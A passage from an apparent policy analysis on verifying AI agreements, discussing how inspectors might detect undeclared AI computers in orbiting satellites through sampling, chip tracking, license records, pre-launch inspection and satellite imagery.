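The plan also needs a treaty, because a satellite can easily move away from an inspector. Huber proposes that the parties agree on yearly quotas, advance notice and a period when the target holds its orbit. An inspector normally saves fuel by changing altitude and waiting while the pull of the Earth's bulge turns its orbit into line with the target's. This does not work between sun-synchronous orbits, which suit computing, because they all turn at the same rate. Inspectors can still work efficiently if the satellites share a few crowded orbital planes, but each scattered satellite can take up much of an inspector's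 mission. Huber would leave the difficult cases to other kinds of inspection, such as checks on the ground.

Huber's figures for random sampling are more encouraging. Inspectors who checked a tenth of the constellation would have a 37 percent chance of finding at least one warhead if there were five. By the same formula, the chance would be about 61 percent if there were 10 and 99 percent if there were 50. Sampling would therefore suit an agreement that could tolerate a few small undeclared computers but not a large fleet, provided that inspectors had a test for computers as good as Huber's for warheads.

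### Shortening the list of suspects

Two ways to reduce false alarms are to improve the test and to apply it only to satellites that are more likely to matter.

Inspectors could rule out most satellites by size, because a satellite with small solar arrays cannot run many accelerators. Declared data centers would go on a separate list, and sealed monitors could keep checking them. License files would explain why some of the remaining satellites are large, for example by showing that a radar uses most of the power. Inspectors could clear others by looking inside them before launch.

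Suppose, again for illustration, that these steps reduced the 14,000 satellites to 200 and that all 10 hidden computers were among them. The same test would produce 9 true alarms and about 2 false ones, so an alarm would be right more than 80 percent of the time. The improvement depends on honest records, because if a false license file had removed two of the 10 from the list, nobody would test those two.

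Records about chips could help catch such a lie. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. The owners of hundreds of thousands of others, and perhaps millions, are unknown. New chips would be easier to track because a handful of firms make the most important parts. If a state had to account for each chip from the factory onward, it would have to explain any delivery to a satellite manufacturer that had declared no computers.

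*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests looking for undeclared data centers on the ground by examining suppliers' records of specialized components and by checking building designs, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, which could rule out hidden rooms. For satellites, the equivalent records would be orders for large radiators and solar arrays. Inspectors could compare a satellite's design with the finished satellite and ask about any mounting space or power supply that its declared purpose did not explain.

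States would also need to know what was about to be launched. Morozova and Vasyanin note that a 2006 study for the International Academy of Astronautics and a UN expert group in 2013 both favored notice before launch, but no one has settled which organization would collect it. Notice alone would shorten the list only slightly, since a state could make its notice as vague as its registration. Inspection before launch would shorten it much more, but satellites from states that did not accept inspectors would stay on the list.

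### Whether a large computer could stay hidden

Some people might think the worry about undeclared orbital computers is exaggerated, because a large one would be too conspicuous to hide, given its launches, solar arrays and heat. A fleet with 100,000 accelerators, for example, would need more than 400 large satellites.

A computer too small to find on the ground could stand out in orbit because of the solar panels it would need. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite images reliably reveal data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 accelerators. A data center with 100 accelerators fits in a 12-meter container and looks like ordinary equipment. In orbit, those accelerators would draw about 100 kilowatts and need some 245 square meters of efficient solar cells, more than most satellites have today.

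But the argument is strongest while such satellites are rare. If SpaceX launched the first 100,000 satellites of Starmind, another 400 of similar size would increase the number by only 0.4 percent. Observers would still detect each one, but its large arrays would no longer be unusual. States could make undeclared satellites stand out again by declaring how many large satellites they had. If a government declared 100,000 and trackers counted 100,400, the government would have to explain the extra 400.

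The argument also applies only to large fleets. A single satellite could exceed the strictest proposed cap on AI training, so a search for hundreds of satellites could miss a violation.

Finding a large satellite also does not prove what it is for. Scher and Thiergart write that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, or sometimes even from other industrial buildings. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis showed differences between companies' announcements and what was on the ground. The images supported rough estimates of capacity but could not show the chips indoors. Such images can help reveal that a company has exaggerated or concealed construction, but they are much weaker evidence of how it uses a finished building.

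Tracking and photographs can find a satellite and show the most power it could have, but showing that it carries accelerators would take factory records, a witness or an inspection before launch. The dispute over Cosmos 2553 showed the same limit for weapons.

The evidence is therefore weakest for a registered satellite whose stated function is true but incomplete. If China asked about 400 large American satellites registered under code C, the United States could answer that they relayed communications. China could then compare the heat from their radiators with the radio power they transmitted. The American answer would be doubtful if a satellite turned nearly all its power into heat. But a satellite that relayed signals by laser might also radiate most of its power as heat, and an operator could run computers and relay equipment on the same satellite.
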